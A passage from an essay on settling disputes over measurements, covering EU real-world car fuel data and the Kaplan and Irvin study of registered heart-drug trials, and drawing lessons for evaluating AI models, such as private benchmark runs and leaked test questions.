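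These gaps are larger than the ICCT's 14 percent, but the two sources aren't directly comparable. One covers Germany and depends on volunteers, while the other covers the whole EU but started with a small, non-random share of cars. Pooling more data should help make the EU sample more representative. *Towards zero CO2 emissions*, a study in the Commission's research repository, uses readings from 7.7 million cars registered between 2021 and 2023 to examine how technology, behaviour and geography affect emissions.

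A car can use more fuel on the road than in the laboratory without its manufacturer having cheated, because people drive faster, carry more luggage and use more heating than the test allows for. But the European Environment Agency publishes the average gap for each manufacturer and fuel type, so an unusually large one is visible. Manufacturers still supply much of the data, which is a weakness, though national inspections give the authorities readings to check it against.

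The law requires the Commission to monitor these readings to check whether the laboratory figures still represent actual driving. People may still disagree about what to do when they don't. CarAdvice's *Real-world emissions 20 per cent higher than test results claim* reports calls for another revision of the test, but manufacturers would presumably learn to pass the new version too.

### Registering drug trials in advance

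Fuel readings can expose a misleading test after the product is on sale, while trial registration is meant to prevent misleading results in the first place. Before the results are known, investigators enter the trial in a public register such as ClinicalTrials.gov and name its primary outcome, the main thing the treatment is supposed to improve. They still design the trial, but they can't quietly change what counts as success after seeing the data.

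The temptation is considerable because a large trial measures many things. Suppose that a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of appearing significantly beneficial on any one outcome, and that the outcomes are independent. With *k* outcomes, the chance of at least one apparent success is

1 − 0.975ᵏ,

or about 40 percent for 20 outcomes.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. All tested drugs or dietary supplements against heart and circulatory disease, and each cost at least $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8 percent) published from 2000 onwards.

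None of the earlier trials had been registered before publication, but all of the later ones had. Kaplan and Irvin think registration is the best explanation they examined for the drop in successes. They also found a significant positive result on some other cardiovascular measure in 12 of the 25 later trials. Without registration, the investigators might have presented that measure as the main one, and the share of successes would have looked about the same as in the earlier trials.

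This is suggestive, but the study can't separate registration from anything else that changed around 2000, because it has no unregistered trials from the later period or registered ones from the earlier period. Doctors may have been treating patients in the comparison groups better by then, which would leave less for a new drug to improve. Kaplan and Irvin mention another possibility, that fewer effective heart drugs were in development.

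They did rule out some simpler explanations. The later trials were no more likely to compare a drug with an effective rival, since 64 percent used a placebo, against 60 percent before. Nor did industry money disappear, because companies helped to fund or supply 23 of the 25 later trials. (Going by the Cochrane review of sponsorship, this should have made successes more common, if anything.)

Another possible explanation is that the earlier trials chose easier targets. Many measured things like blood pressure or the width of an artery, which a drug can improve without preventing a single heart attack. The study's list of trials allows a rough check:

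| Main outcome | Published before 2000 | Published from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or events such as heart attacks and strokes | 7 of 14 found a benefit | 1 of 21 found a benefit |
| Other measures, such as blood pressure | 10 of 16 found a benefit | 1 of 4 found a benefit |

The later trials did concentrate on deaths and events, but the decline is just as steep among only the trials that measured those outcomes. Easier targets therefore can't be the main reason for the decline.

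The dates in the same list fit the registration theory less well. Funding for 18 of the 25 later trials had begun before 2000, so the investigators had planned many of them before registration became the norm. They registered these trials before publication, but perhaps not before the trials started. Some may have had a fixed primary outcome all along, regardless of what registration required.

The 8 percent figure is also rough. It comes from two successes in 25 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 26 percent. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a later review of very large trials in many areas of medicine, found that 33 of 120 (about 28 percent) favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Large trials often fail to find a benefit, and the low success rate in the heart trials after 2000 may partly reflect chance as well as more honest reporting.

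Registration is still worth copying because it costs little and makes one kind of selective reporting easy to spot. But it would be weaker for AI, because a company can privately run a benchmark in an afternoon, see a good result, and then register the test. Nobody could do that secretly with a heart trial involving thousands of patients. The register would therefore also need to cover private runs, or the tests would need to use items the company hasn't seen.

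### What the successes share, and where AI differs

The cases that made the most progress gave both sides more direct data than the other side's summary. York and Oregon had the patient records, American and Soviet scientists each took their own measurements of the same explosion, and the environment agency receives readings from individual cars. None of these cases depended on a neutral expert to announce the correct answer. Yale, which came closest to a neutral body, deliberately commissioned two analyses.

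Committing to a method in advance also helped. The two medical teams deposited their protocols, and the superpowers agreed on the procedures before either bomb went off. This made it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result as an invention after the fact, though it didn't make the results agree.

The parties also had political, legal or commercial reasons to take part. Medtronic faced a Senate inquiry and a damaged reputation. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to ratify the treaty, and European carmakers have a legal duty to supply fuel data. An AI developer that does well under the current arrangements has less reason to cooperate, unless a regulator or a large customer insists.

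Even with a willing developer, a reanalysis would have trouble keeping up with new models. Yale's project took 22 months from Medtronic's agreement to publication, and the protein did not change in that time. CAISI found DeepSeek's models more expensive than an American rival, then less than 11 months later found a newer one cheaper on most benchmarks. A two-year reanalysis of a disputed AI result would probably describe a model that few people still used. The fuel readings are a better example to follow here, because the EU settled the procedure once and now applies it to every new car without waiting for a dispute.

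Calibration is also harder for AI. The rock under Kazakhstan stayed the same, so a measurement there in 1988 could improve estimates of explosions years earlier. A correction for one AI model may be wrong for the next, as the three ways of scoring MMLU showed.

AI tests may also have nothing to calibrate against. A bomb releases a definite amount of energy, and a car burns a definite amount of fuel, even if people argue about how to measure them. No model has a known quantity of "cyber capability" that a developer and a regulator could both use to check their tests. They could agree on narrower quantities, such as the share of a fixed set of software faults that a model repairs under stated conditions. They would then be in much the same position as York and Oregon, who had the same numbers but disagreed about which patients to group together.

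Finally, AI models can learn from a published test. The closest parallel is with cars, but carmakers need years to engineer a new model around a test, whereas an AI developer can add leaked questions to its next round of training, even by accident. The EU's solution was to measure fuel use on the road, where a car can do well only by using less fuel. AI companies could collect similar evidence about ordinary work, for example by recording how often customers keep the code that a model writes, if they can protect customers' privacy. They can't do this for the most dangerous capabilities, such as helping with chemical weapons, because the evidence would come only after attacks had happened.
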